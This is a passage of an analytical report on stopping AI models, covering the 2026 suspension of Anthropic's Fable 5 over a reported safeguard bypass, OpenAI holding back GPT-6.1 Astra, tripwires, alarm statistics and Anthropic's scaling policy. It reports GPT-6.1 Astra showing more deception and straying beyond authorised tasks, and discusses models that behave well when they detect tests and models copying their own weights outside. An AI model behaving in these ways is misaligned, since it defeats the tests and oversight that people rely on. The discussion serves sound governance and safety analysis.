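The order applied "until further notice", according to the text Mowshowitz quotes. It did not state what Anthropic had to do or when officials would review the controls. The next day Sacks said the administration wanted to lift them once Anthropic had patched the bypass, Tom's Hardware reported. But according to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts think no AI model can meet that standard, so requiring it for a restart would have kept Fable offline permanently.

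Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington over the weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Around that time, prediction markets gave a 12% chance that Fable would return by 19 June and about a 55% chance by 1 July. Customers had to decide whether to switch products based on odds like these. Britain's prime minister asked for an exemption for British users, and the administration refused.

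The government first restored access on 26 June, when it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable, the public version, returned the next day. Fable had been offline for more than 18 days after three days on the market.

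The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help write standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic also trained a new classifier with the government's help. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and those requests then go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic doesn't say how much more often this happens.

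*Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes complaints from some users that the restored model was worse at coding and at answering basic biology questions. The new classifier probably explains the coding complaints, but Fable had been passing most biology questions to Opus 4.8 since its launch. Many subscribers' plans also included only limited use of Fable. Anthropic had announced before the shutdown that it would soon start charging subscribers separately for the model, so the order did not cause all of that change.

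Other consequences have outlasted the shutdown. Security expert Alex Stamos, whom Mowshowitz quotes from The Verge, said companies were signing backup contracts with suppliers outside the United States and preparing to run models they could host themselves. French and British politicians argued that their countries had become too dependent on American AI. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality.

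Some of these changes could prove useful, since a hospital with a second supplier is safer if its first one fails for any reason. But the hospital has to pay for that protection, and restoring the model cannot win back all the business Anthropic lost. In October the company told prospective shareholders that similar government action could happen again and could seriously harm its reputation whatever the outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

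The suspension also delayed the security teams using Mythos, who were trying to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers found them. Mythos had no cybersecurity safeguards for its approved users to bypass, so suspending it did nothing about the gap in Fable. Officials' worries about who was on the list might have justified removing particular organisations, and Anthropic had already removed a telecommunications company at the government's request.

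### Was the Fable alarm false?

Whether the alarm was false depends first on which event is meant. If it was the discovery of a bypass, that had already happened. If it was a serious cyberattack made possible by Fable, Anthropic knew of no harm from any bypass when it shut the models down. The models also returned with a better classifier, so a summer without such an attack could not show what would have happened if Fable had stayed online unchanged.

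The strongest evidence against the government's view comes from tests of other models. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much less capable model. Taking Fable offline could not keep that ability from attackers, because they could get it from other models. In the running example, a precaution that would prevent less than 5% of the loss is not worth its cost even if the event is certain. Withdrawing Fable to stop attackers from doing what Haiku could already do would be such a precaution.

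Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to the report. She later said that the flaws were either already public or planted by the researchers, and that turning the model's answers into test scripts took several manual steps. She considered the work in the report a normal part of defending software.

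These findings show that the examples in the report were not very dangerous, but they do not, on their own, show how much further someone could have taken the same technique. Anthropic answers that the technique unlocked only probably harmless tasks that its classifiers block as a precaution, and did not come close to unlocking dangerous abilities. Mowshowitz proposed testing this directly by choosing real tasks that Mythos could do and weaker models could not, and seeing whether the bypass made Fable do them.

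Anthropic had an interest in finding that its product was safe. It also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic describes their view accurately, the case for an emergency order is weaker, because the old safeguards were the ones Fable had on 12 June. But this does not show how officials should have judged Amazon's report that afternoon, before anyone had done those tests.

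The government may also have had evidence that it did not publish. Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company. Mowshowitz cites reporting by The Verge that the story confused Fable with an earlier incident. The Next Web was still treating the claim as unconfirmed when the models returned. An anonymous suspicion is too little to justify an 18-day shutdown, though a confirmed attack would change the assessment completely.

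On the published evidence, the danger was probably much smaller than the response implied. Taking both models offline for a few hours or days to find out how far the bypass went would have been defensible. The case for keeping them from everyone for two more weeks is weak, particularly after tests showed that older models could do what Amazon had demonstrated.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and stopping before release

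Three months later, OpenAI stopped a model at an earlier stage, before release. CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the company announced on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October launch after tests found more deception and more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

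No customer had to replace GPT-6.1 Astra at short notice, because nobody had built anything on it. Users could continue with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI could repair the newer model, train another or abandon it without setting a deadline for anyone else.

When a company holds back a new model, people go without whatever it does better than the previous one, but this loss usually grows slowly from zero. Suppose the new model would give its users one more unit of benefit a day than the old one. If the company delays it for 20 days, users lose 20 units. If the company releases it and then withdraws it for 20 days, users lose the same 20 units and also have to rebuild the work that depended on it. If rebuilding sets them back another 30 units, they lose two and a half times as much from the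 withdrawal as they would have from the delay.

This comparison supports testing before release, but testing cannot replace the power to withdraw a product. Some flaws emerge only when many more people use a product than took part in its trials, as happened with RotaShield. GPT-6 Astra also carried risks as a fallback, since OpenAI classed it as able to find and exploit unknown security flaws with little human guidance.

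Researchers who commented in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight, because the company had applied its own standard voluntarily. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but noted that the published information did not show how likely this one was to cause harm. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the decision prevented a disaster or delayed a harmless model, though they can more easily see that it left nobody without a service they relied on.

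### Comparing the stoppages

| | Airspace, 2010 | RotaShield, 1999 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Past engine failures and a forecast of the ash's path | 15 reported cases, then studies that confirmed a risk | A report of a narrow bypass, whose importance Anthropic disputed | OpenAI's own safety tests |
| Scope | All flights in any forecast ash | All American infants, and in practice infants everywhere | Every user of both models | No existing users |
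| Notice | Hours | Immediate suspension, then three months before withdrawal | 90 minutes, by Anthropic's account | None needed |
| Fallback | Trains and ferries, but little for long journeys | Hospital care, which was scarce in poor countries | Opus 4.8 and rival models | GPT-6 Astra |
| Restart rule | No ash, later replaced by a concentration limit | None | None in the order | OpenAI's own standard |
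| Result | Flights resumed after about six days | The vaccine never returned to general use | Fable returned after more than 18 days | OpenAI held the model back |

The strength of the evidence did not determine how long each stoppage lasted. The evidence of harm was strongest for RotaShield, but even that evidence supported bringing the vaccine back in countries where rotavirus killed many children. Flights resumed within a week, while the volcano was still erupting, because regulators agreed on a numerical limit that airlines could meet. Fable's return took weeks of negotiation, partly because Anthropic and the government had not agreed on what would count as a fix.

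A broad shutdown is easier to justify when people have a good fallback. Most people who lost Fable could use Opus 4.8 that evening, although their work might be slower or worse. Families in poor countries who went without a rotavirus vaccine often had no hospital within reach. The closure of nuclear plants after Fukushima shows that even a working fallback can kill people, in that case through dirtier air and more expensive heating.

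### A procedure for an emergency withdrawal

An official who waits for certainty may act too late, so weak evidence can justify a short stop. Suppose a service is worth 3 a day to its users, and someone reports a flaw that has a 10% chance of being serious. If the flaw is serious, each day online carries a 20% chance of a loss of 1,000. The expected loss from staying online is 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000, or 20 a day, which exceeds the service's value of 3 a day, so the operator should switch it off while engineers investigate.

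Suppose they then find only a 1% chance that the flaw is serious. The expected loss falls to 2 a day, which is less than the value of the service, so the service should return. The two are equal at a 1.5% chance, so the operator can decide on the first day, before anyone knows what the investigation will find, to restart the service if the chance falls below that. If the operator ignores this rule and keeps the service offline for 18 more days, users lose 54 to avoid an expected loss of 36.

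The same reasoning suggests how to organise a withdrawal:

1. Establish what the product adds to the danger. For an AI model, testers should reproduce the reported behaviour and try the same tasks on models already available. Anthropic had made a first comparison by the evening of 12 June. They should then test whether the flaw also gives access to more dangerous abilities, which may take days.

2. Stop the smallest part that would remove most of the danger. Anthropic might have sent all programming work to Opus 4.8 for a few days and left Fable available for everything else. Attackers could have tried to disguise their requests, so the testers would have had to check that this worked. If no partial stop is reliable, a full one may be necessary.

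3. Give users as much notice as the danger allows, and keep a fallback running. An hour's warning lets a company save its work and move urgent jobs to another model. If attackers are already using the flaw, even an hour may be too long, but officials should then tell the operator enough about the threat for its engineers to look for it.

4. Put the restart rule in the order. It should state what evidence would end the stop, who will judge that evidence and when the order lapses unless officials renew it. A demand for perfect safety is no use, because nobody can meet it. A workable rule for Fable might have required Anthropic to block the reported technique in 99% of attempts and independent testers to find no dangerous ability that weaker models lacked.

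5. Check that the order is lawful before relying on it. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the export-control letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Without one, a company may obey an order it could defeat in court because it cannot afford the fight.

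6. Decide separately for groups with different risks. Withdrawing RotaShield in the United States should have led at once to a funded decision about supplying it elsewhere. For Mythos, officials could have considered each organisation's access separately from the public's access to Fable.

7. Bring the service back in stages, and measure what the new safeguards cost. The first users should be people who lose most from the stop and whose use is easiest to supervise, as the American organisations were that regained Mythos on 26 June. If a new classifier blocks one more attack in a million requests but also interrupts 10,000 harmless ones, the operator should know both figures before making it permanent.

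Anthropic has proposed a common scale for the first of these steps and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would score low on added ability. Because the companies writing the scale also sell the models, officials would need their own testers to check the scores.

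## Setting AI tripwires in advance

When the US government suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, officials and Anthropic argued about what would count as a fix while customers waited. They could have settled that question months earlier. A tripwire is an observable condition that triggers a stated response, and people agree on both in advance, before they know who will lose out.

A complete tripwire has five parts: a signal, the level at which the signal counts as an alarm, a response, a decision-maker and a restart rule. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea for AI, worked through an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. His example is a tripwire for a model that could help a novice make a weapon of mass destruction. The table compares this tripwire with a flood warning.

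| Part | Flood warning | Weapons advice from an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Height of the river upstream | Tests of how well the model can guide a novice |
| Level | 6 metres | A substantial chance that the novice succeeds, such as more than 10% |
| Response | Residents leave the low streets | The developer blocks such advice and protects the model's weights from theft, or stops using the model |
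| Decision-maker | The duty engineer | The developer, with its board and outside auditors as a check |
| Restart rule | Below 5 metres for a day | The safeguards are in place |

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals them can run the model and strip out its safeguards.

Leaving out one part of a tripwire can make the others useless. Armero had plenty of signals in 1985 but no agreed response. The American swine flu programme of 1976 had a response, but officials had not set the level of evidence at which they would reconsider it. The order against Fable had no restart rule.

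### Most alarms will be false

Suppose one in 50 new models is dangerous, and a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Among 1,000 models, the test flags 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 98 of the 980 safe ones. Only 18 of the 116 flagged models (15.5%) are dangerous.

A developer that responded to every flag would therefore be wrong more than five times out of six. It should still respond if its costs resemble those of the town in the running example, which pays 50 to prevent 80% of a loss of 1,000 and so acts at any probability above 6.25%. At those costs, responding to a flag costs 81 on average, including the damage it fails to prevent, compared with 155 for ignoring it.

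The answer depends heavily on the base rate, the share of models that are dangerous. Dangerous models are nine times as likely as safe ones to set off this test, so a flag multiplies the odds of danger by nine. That lifts the probability above 6.25% only if at least one model in about 136 is dangerous. Nobody can count the base rate for a kind of catastrophe that no model has yet caused, and sensible people could easily disagree about whether it is nearer 1 in 50 or 1 in 500.

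A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. A model that fails two tests of this quality has a 62% chance of being dangerous. If it fails one and passes the other, the probability returns to 2%, and the developer can stand down. But a second test adds little if it misses the same dangerous models as the first. For example, a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could pass both. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models' awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

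Developers can also reduce false alarms by raising the level. Suppose a stricter version of the test flags only 1% of safe models but catches only 60% of dangerous ones. More than half of its alarms would be genuine, but for every 1,000 models tested it would miss eight dangerous ones, while the more sensitive test would miss two. Responses and damage would therefore cost slightly more in total, 11,490 compared with 11,400. An official who judged the tests by their share of false alarms would greatly prefer the strict one, even though it would not lower the total cost.

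### What a quieter alarm costs in delay

Developers also track daily figures, such as the share of requests that look like attempts to write malware. They want to detect a shift quickly without reacting to random variation.

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page published a method for this called the cumulative sum. Suppose a harmful change would raise the daily figure by one standard deviation, the typical size of its random variation. Each day the operator measures how many standard deviations the figure is above its normal average, subtracts one half and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the operator resets it to zero. The total tends to fall by half a point a day in normal times, so it stays low, but tends to rise by half a point a day after the change. The alarm sounds when the total passes a chosen level.

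| Alarm level | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after a real change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 100 days | 6 days |
| 5.1 | 1,000 days | 10.5 days |
| 7.4 | 10,000 days | 15 days |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about four and a half days. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that when false alarms are rare, no method can do much better than this. If γ is the average time between false alarms, the shortest possible delay in the worst case is roughly:

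delay ≈ ln(γ) / I

The quantity I measures how strongly one day's figure distinguishes the changed state from the normal one. It is 1/2 for a shift of one standard deviation and 1/8 for a shift half that size. With the weaker signal, making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by about 18 more days.

An operator with weeks of lead time can use an alarm that very rarely goes off falsely, even if it is slower to detect a real change. If attackers need only a week to do damage, an alarm that takes ten days is useless, and the operator has to accept a false alarm every few months or find a clearer signal. A clearer signal is usually better, since doubling the size of the shift relative to the noise cuts the detection delay to about a quarter.

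Page's method assumes that the operator knows how the system normally behaves. That is reasonable for a factory, where the method became popular, but much less so for a company that replaces its product every few months.

### If-then commitments

In 2023, Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to develop a policy built around tripwires. In an if-then commitment, a developer pledges to have stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated capability, the tripwire, and to delay the model if the safeguards are not ready. Both people who expected dangerous models within a year and people who never expected them could support this. If the sceptics were right, developers would pay for little more than the tests.

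Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer compares the early versions. OpenAI graded several kinds of risk as low, medium, high or critical. It would release only models that scored medium or below after safeguards, and would continue developing only those that scored high or below. Google DeepMind specified the critical capability levels that would trigger safeguards much more fully than the safeguards themselves, which managers would choose case by case.

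Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since adopted frameworks like Anthropic's. The idea has also influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. At least one developer, OpenAI, has delayed a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its own tests.

The signal has been the hardest part of a tripwire to build. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would give novices basic equipment and an AI model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a group without the model. Researchers can set similar laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, but these are slow and expensive, so most tests use something easier, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these easier tests probably couldn't advise terrorists competently, but a good score doesn't establish that it could.

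Developers can handle part of this uncertainty with a buffer, which means responding when tests suggest that the dangerous capability is near rather than present. The size of the buffer should depend on how fast the model is improving and how long the safeguards take to build. Suppose a model's score rises by 2 points a month and the safeguards take six months to build. The developer should start building when the score is 12 points below the danger level. If the score then starts rising by 4 points a month, it will reach the danger level in three months, three months before the safeguards are ready.

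### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic's policy grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was meant mainly to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons, and to make the model's weights harder to steal. The company applied ASL-3 to the relevant models in May 2025 without having established that any of them had crossed the threshold.

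Anthropic (2026) later called this situation a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, whose results were also ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish, a severe form of the delay problem.

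Acting under this much doubt was reasonable because the response cost fairly little. Anthropic reports that it could implement ASL-3 unilaterally and at a reasonable cost to its business. If a safeguard costs 5 and would prevent 800 of a loss of 1,000, it is worth adopting when the chance of that loss is above about 0.6%, so there is little need to resolve the dispute over the tests first. The company can also remove the safeguard if it proves unnecessary. A halt that cost 400 and prevented the same 800 would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 50%, and an ambiguous biology test could not justify it.

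It remains unknown whether ASL-3 was a false alarm, because a quiet year does not show whether the safeguards stopped an attack.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February, removed that language.

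One reason was that the thresholds were ambiguous. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and rival companies to act, but a company that is unsure whether it has crossed one cannot make a strong case to them. American politics had also shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards that higher levels seemed to need were also beyond any one company. The research organisation RAND had written that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

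Anthropic also argued that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead and would leave it unable to do safety research on the most advanced models. In the threshold formula, this argument concerns how effective a pause would be. Suppose a pause costs 100 and the potential loss is 1,000. If every developer stops and the pause prevents 80% of the loss, it is worthwhile at any probability above 12.5%. If only one stops and the others soon build the same thing, the pause might prevent 10% of the loss, which raises the threshold to 100%.

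The other problem was that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. Doing so could have forced it into ruinously expensive safeguards or a pause, so its staff had a reason to read ambiguous results as reassuring. In the same example, if the company itself would suffer only 100 of the 1,000 loss, a pause that prevents 80% of the loss would save it at most 80 and cost it 100. A company that counted only its own losses would then never declare the threshold crossed, even when it was certain.

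Many people had understood the pledge as binding, and some critics said that people had made career decisions because of it. In their view, a company that can rewrite a promise as soon as keeping it would hurt has not promised anything. Anthropic's defenders could point out that the pledge had always had an escape clause. But the original clause applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was much broader, letting Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund observe that the pledge had always been conditional, but that Anthropic gave the impression it was firm and did not correct people who thought so.

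Williams and Freund wrote for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, though the views are their own. They disliked the revision at first, mainly because dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown that a leading developer thought the danger was serious. It would cause much less alarm if Anthropic reported that the risk was too high and then justified releasing the model anyway. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own policies and cite Anthropic as the excuse.

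Williams and Freund viewed Anthropic's revised policy more favourably after a closer look. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to try to match any competitor's better ones at a similar cost. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models that it uses only internally, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think admitting this is better than keeping a pledge the company would not honour. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to redact. It could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget for safety goals.

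Some early evidence suggests that non-binding goals can work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one of its goals in October 2026, nearly three months early, by completing an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards. That goal helped the company's products and did not require it to give up a launch, so it is a weak test of what Anthropic would do when safety and revenue conflict.

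The revision solved the incentive problem by making it less burdensome to declare a threshold crossed. Anthropic could instead have tried giving the decision to outside evaluators. They do not lose revenue when they warn of a danger, though they need deep access to the company and its permission to publish. When METR assessed Anthropic later in 2026, it received that access but only partial permission to publish.

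### Observed progress and expected progress

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because models could then improve faster than people can test them or build safeguards. Under the old policy, one threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model had reached it, the company would have had to publish a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 replaced this with a single, higher threshold, the ability to compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

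Anthropic reworded the threshold again in July. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the new version applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI's contribution is a plausible explanation. Adding "or expects" meant that a forecast could also set off the tripwire, which had previously depended on observation.

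In a review of Anthropic's first Risk Report, METR (2026) agreed that the February models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but did not think the report had shown this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR recommended better surveys and more leading indicators, which change before the thing they predict.

In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But in the private version of the report, the company gave a central estimate of just under 2 and considered a figure above 2 plausible (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

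METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it possible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible, because an early warning should come while the risk is still low.

METR wrote that review as part of a larger assessment, for which its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate of a 1.9-times speed-up on an index that combines many benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate was only 1.4 times when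 the analysis included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but was very unsure.

Whether an estimate of 1.9 sets off a tripwire at 2 depends on how sure the decision-maker has to be, and the tripwire's level doesn't specify that. A company that went by the best estimate would wait, and so would one that required 95% confidence, since the interval starts at 1.5. But if the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, there was about a 40% chance that the true figure was 2 or more, which is ample for a response that takes little money or effort.

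Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read it as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. At the time, Anthropic said in its investor prospectus only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the assessment, Anthropic amended the prospectus to say that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before the amendment, Anthropic had said in its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading.

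The case for acting on forecasts is that they give companies more time to prepare. If a safeguard takes six months to build and a company starts only after it sees the pace of progress double, its models will make a year's worth of progress, at the old pace, before the safeguard is ready. Cotra thinks the acceleration could also compound, which would leave even less time.

Forecasts can also underestimate progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. A tripwire that relied on their forecasts alone would not have triggered. Accepting either an observation or a forecast, as Anthropic's wording does, avoids some of these misses but causes more false alarms.

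Outsiders also find it much harder to check a forecast. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers. METR could say that evidence was redacted and that its conclusions depended on it, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see. METR reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

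Under the February version of the policy, crossing this threshold committed Anthropic only to pursuing the relevant goals on its Roadmap. The company declared the threshold crossed on a forecast, within nine months of removing the heavy penalty for doing so. This fits its argument that the old penalty discouraged candour. But other pressures could also explain the declaration, since METR had just published its findings, and a company selling shares can face legal claims if its prospectus misleads investors. Critics of the revision can fairly reply that an honest declaration is of limited use if it commits the company to so little.

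### Automatic and graduated responses

An automatic response starts as soon as the signal reaches a set level. Its great advantage is that people under pressure, such as a company with a launch date, cannot talk themselves out of it. It also saves time, which the people of Armero needed in 1985. But if 84% of alarms are false, an automatic halt would repeatedly stop work on safe models, and the developers would soon want to change the level or abolish the rule. A discretionary response can take account of facts that the test's designers did not foresee, but it also brings back the incentives that the tripwire was supposed to remove.

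Splitting the response into steps avoids much of this conflict. Suppose a developer can delay a flagged model's public release and limit it to supervised users, which costs 15 and prevents 60% of a loss of 1,000. Also halting all work on the model costs another 35 and prevents another 20% of the original loss. The delay and limits are worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above 2.5%, but adding the halt is worthwhile only if it is above 17.5%.

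After one flag from the test described earlier, the probability of danger is 15.5%, so the developer should impose the limits and run a second, independent test. If the model fails again, the probability rises to 62% and the developer should halt. If it passes, the probability returns to 2% and the developer should lift the limits. The average loss from a flagged model is 66 under this plan, compared with 81 if the developer halts at the first flag. The loss is lower only if the second test is quick and a halt would still work a few days later. If the danger were a model copying its own weights to outside computers, a few days might be too long, and it would be better to halt at the first flag.

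The limits can be automatic because they cause little disruption and are easy to lift. The halt requires judgement, but the developer can constrain that judgement in advance. For example, the rule might impose a halt after two failed tests unless a named executive overrides it in writing and sends the reasons to the board and an outside evaluator. This leaves room for discretion but makes an override embarrassing. An executive determined to launch could still override a correct alarm, so where the possible harm extends far beyond the company, there is a good case for giving the override power to a regulator instead.

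Anthropic carried out the moderate step, ASL-3, on ambiguous evidence, but withdrew its promise to halt before ever using it. This suggests that a series of small steps is more likely to be carried out than a single drastic one, even though the drastic one looks tougher.

### Incidents that set off no alarm

Tripwires can also cover incidents that happen once a model is in use. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) asked whether such tripwires would catch the incidents they are meant for. They used rules from public health, finance and other fields to write eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. Each incident passes through the criteria in order, after which countries coordinate a response, share information, or take no international action.

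Gomez and colleagues then took ten incidents and asked what the criteria would have led officials to do, at which step, and on what evidence. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to find when the response would change. Five incidents would have led to a coordinated response, two to an alert and three to no action. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, such as a cyber-espionage campaign in which a group linked to China used Anthropic's Claude Code.

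The tests showed that authorities would miss serious incidents under existing law. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly don't require a developer to report an incident until it has caused harm. Under the Californian law, even the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it causes death, injury or property damage. The developer can see the theft but not what the thieves do afterwards, so it may never learn that it has to report. Public health rules avoid this problem for the worst diseases. A country must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox.

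A rule applied to each incident separately can also miss many small harms that add up. In the Grok case, the chatbot's users were at one point generating about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. Any single image might rank as moderately serious, and only the total shows the scale. European financial rules deal with this by requiring banks to add together incidents that share a cause.

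Some legal thresholds are too vague to test, and others are too high. A developer cannot easily measure an infringement of fundamental rights, one of the AI Act's triggers. SB 53 sets precise thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, but a breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below both. The financial rules use several moderate thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption lasting more than 24 hours.

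Tripwires are hardest to set for harms that are always occurring at some rate. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A tripwire would be triggered constantly if it counted this as an incident, and never if it didn't. Gomez and colleagues propose watching for abnormal changes in the rate, as banks do with fraud. If 0.07% became 0.08%, about 70,000 more people would be affected each week, and a method like Page's cumulative sum could detect the shift. Companies would first have to agree on definitions, which each developer now chooses for itself, and collect enough data to establish a normal rate.

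In one of the incidents that led to no action, OpenAI's internal systems had flagged a user's violent conversations, but the company allegedly did not alert the authorities, and the user later carried out a school shooting. The criteria excluded the case because AI had not caused the attack. If the allegation is true, the company failed to report a warning sign rather than to detect one. Gomez and colleagues argue more generally for mandatory reporting, because developers see most early warnings and have the least to gain from passing them on.

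Their study is small. They chose the ten incidents themselves, tested their own criteria, and acknowledge that other assessors might judge some cases differently. Nearly all the incidents were serious enough to have already attracted attention. Such a sample can show what a set of triggers misses, but not how often harmless events would set them off. Regulators would need to know that before using the triggers to impose anything as costly as a shutdown.

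## Pausing AI development early or late

A tripwire delays the decision to stop until a test or incident triggers it. Some researchers think stopping then will be too late and want governments to halt development of more capable AI models now. Others would pause later, or not at all. They disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and which losses people could recover from if they got the timing wrong.

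A pause delays benefits. Companies can earn much of the lost revenue later, but patients who die in the meantime will never benefit. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would result in six million deaths that it could have prevented.

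A country that pauses alone uses up its lead. It can resume while its rivals are still behind, but if they catch up, it may never regain that lead. A false alarm also reduces political support for pausing, which may not recover in time for a second pause.

If AI development is paused too late, humans could permanently lose control over AI and perhaps go extinct. Even a small chance of such a loss can justify an expensive precaution, but only if the precaution works. A pause prevents nothing if developers build the same dangerous model a year later and no more safely. Much of the dispute is therefore about what people would do with the extra time.

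### GPT-2 and the letter of 2023

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI released only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full one to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then two recent graduates had released their own copy, and OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

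The forecast was wrong about GPT-2 but partly right about its successors. In 2024 OpenAI reported that five covert influence operations had used its newer models to write posts and comments, though none had gained much of an audience. The precaution also had little downside. OpenAI could end it at any time by publishing the model, but it could not have taken a published model back from people who had copied it.

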